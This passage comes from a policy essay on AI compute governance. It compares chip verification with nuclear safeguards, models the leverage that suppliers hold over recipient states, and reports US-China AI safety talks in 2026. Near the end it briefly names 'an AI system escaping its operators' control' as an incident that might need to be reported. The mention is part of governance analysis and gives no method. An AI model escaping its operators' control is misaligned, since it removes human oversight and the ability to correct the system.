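Nuclear material is also easier to inspect than AI computing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't shrink each year, whereas better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability about threefold annually. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a country's records, but counting chips doesn't show what they have computed.

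Reactors use up their fuel, so a buyer without its own enrichment plant has to keep returning to a supplier. An AI chip runs for years, and its owner needs the supplier again only to replace it or to keep up with competitors.

O'Keefe notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Denying chips therefore deprives the buyer of much more, and an inspector has many more legitimate activities to sort through. Trager and colleagues add that the established nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, while the leading AI states are commercial and military rivals who would worry about what an inspector might learn.

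### Benefits a state can keep and benefits a supplier can withdraw

O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets" such as chips or model weights. But if suppliers can take everything back, the recipient is as dependent as before. Suppose a benefit is worth b a year, obeying the rules costs k a year, and a state that leaves would keep a share s of the benefit. The state gains by staying if

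b − k > s × b, which means (1 − s) × b > k.

Suppose a state receives a benefit worth b and would keep a share s of it if the suppliers cut it off. The suppliers' leverage is the amount the state would lose, (1 − s) × b, and the state's protection against an unfair cutoff is the amount it would keep, s × b. These amounts add up to b, so for a benefit of a given size, increasing one reduces the other.

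The suppliers do not need the largest possible hold, however. If the benefit b is 10 and the compliance cost k is 2, a state that would keep 70 per cent of the benefit after leaving still has reason to stay, because it would lose 3 by leaving and save only 2. If it would keep none of the benefit, the suppliers could make further demands worth up to 8, on trade or anything else, before it had reason to leave. A hold much larger than the cost of compliance mainly gives suppliers room for such demands. Cheaper and less intrusive inspections lower k, so suppliers can allow other states more independence without losing the agreement.

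A state that wants to run a forbidden project has another reason to leave. If the project is worth g a year to that state, the suppliers' hold must exceed k + g to keep it from leaving. The kinds of benefit differ most here, because some make the project easier.

| Benefit | What a departing state keeps | Help with a forbidden project | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips | The chips, for several years | Direct | Little without inspectors or meters |
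| Remote access | Almost nothing | None once access ends | Who uses the chips, and for how long |
| Money | Everything already paid | Indirect, if it can buy chips elsewhere | Little |

Sharing chips gives a state the most independence, but it is also the riskiest option for suppliers. A country that received 1,000 H100s and then expelled the inspectors could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit in about a month. The suppliers could lend the chips instead, but they would need the host government's help to get them back.

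Remote access is the safest offer for suppliers and the easiest to withdraw. Users abroad kept nothing when Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026. Iran had a similar experience with nuclear fuel. In the 1970s it bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but it never received enriched uranium from it, and Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich at home.

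Money falls between the two, because a recipient can spend it on schools or power stations and keep them whatever happens, while donors can pay in instalments so that a state that leaves loses the remaining payments. Cash would do little for a hospital that needs an AI model no supplier will sell it. Paying other states would also reverse the recent American practice of asking for money in return for chips.

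Combining these proposals could work better than any one of them alone. Most computing could stay in monitored data centres, while money and training gave recipients a lasting benefit. Brookings also recommends portability, the ability to move to another provider. That would help a country whose provider raised prices, but not if the United States issued an order that applied to every American provider.

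A reserve outside any one supplier's control would address that problem more directly. Since 2019 the IAEA has held enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for one large power reactor, for eligible countries that lose their supply for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. A similar body could keep AI computing capacity in several countries and publish the only grounds on which it would refuse access. Inspectors could still monitor the chips. But American export law would apply to the chips in any country, so the reserve would be only as reliable as Washington's promise not to interfere with it.

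### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety without making either side's access to chips a condition. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China confirmed the channel and a November dialogue in a one-page statement with few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

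Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

The clearest commitment concerned military uses of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and no major military operation launched without a person taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than President Biden and Xi's 2024 position, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government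 has explained how the pledge will work. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought.

Nothing announced at either meeting limits training, counts chips or admits inspectors. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two days earlier, the Chinese official chairing talks among Asia-Pacific governments had announced a consensus on using AI safely, according to Stan's *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (2026).

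The talks continued even though BIS tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said competition would not affect the military pledge. This suggests the two governments can discuss some dangers while restricting each other's technology, at least when neither side has to give up much or verify the commitments.

An incident channel could become the first stage of something like MIRI's agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they listed events that each had to report at once, including an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar list for AI might include the theft of a dangerous model's weights or an AI system escaping its operators' control. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
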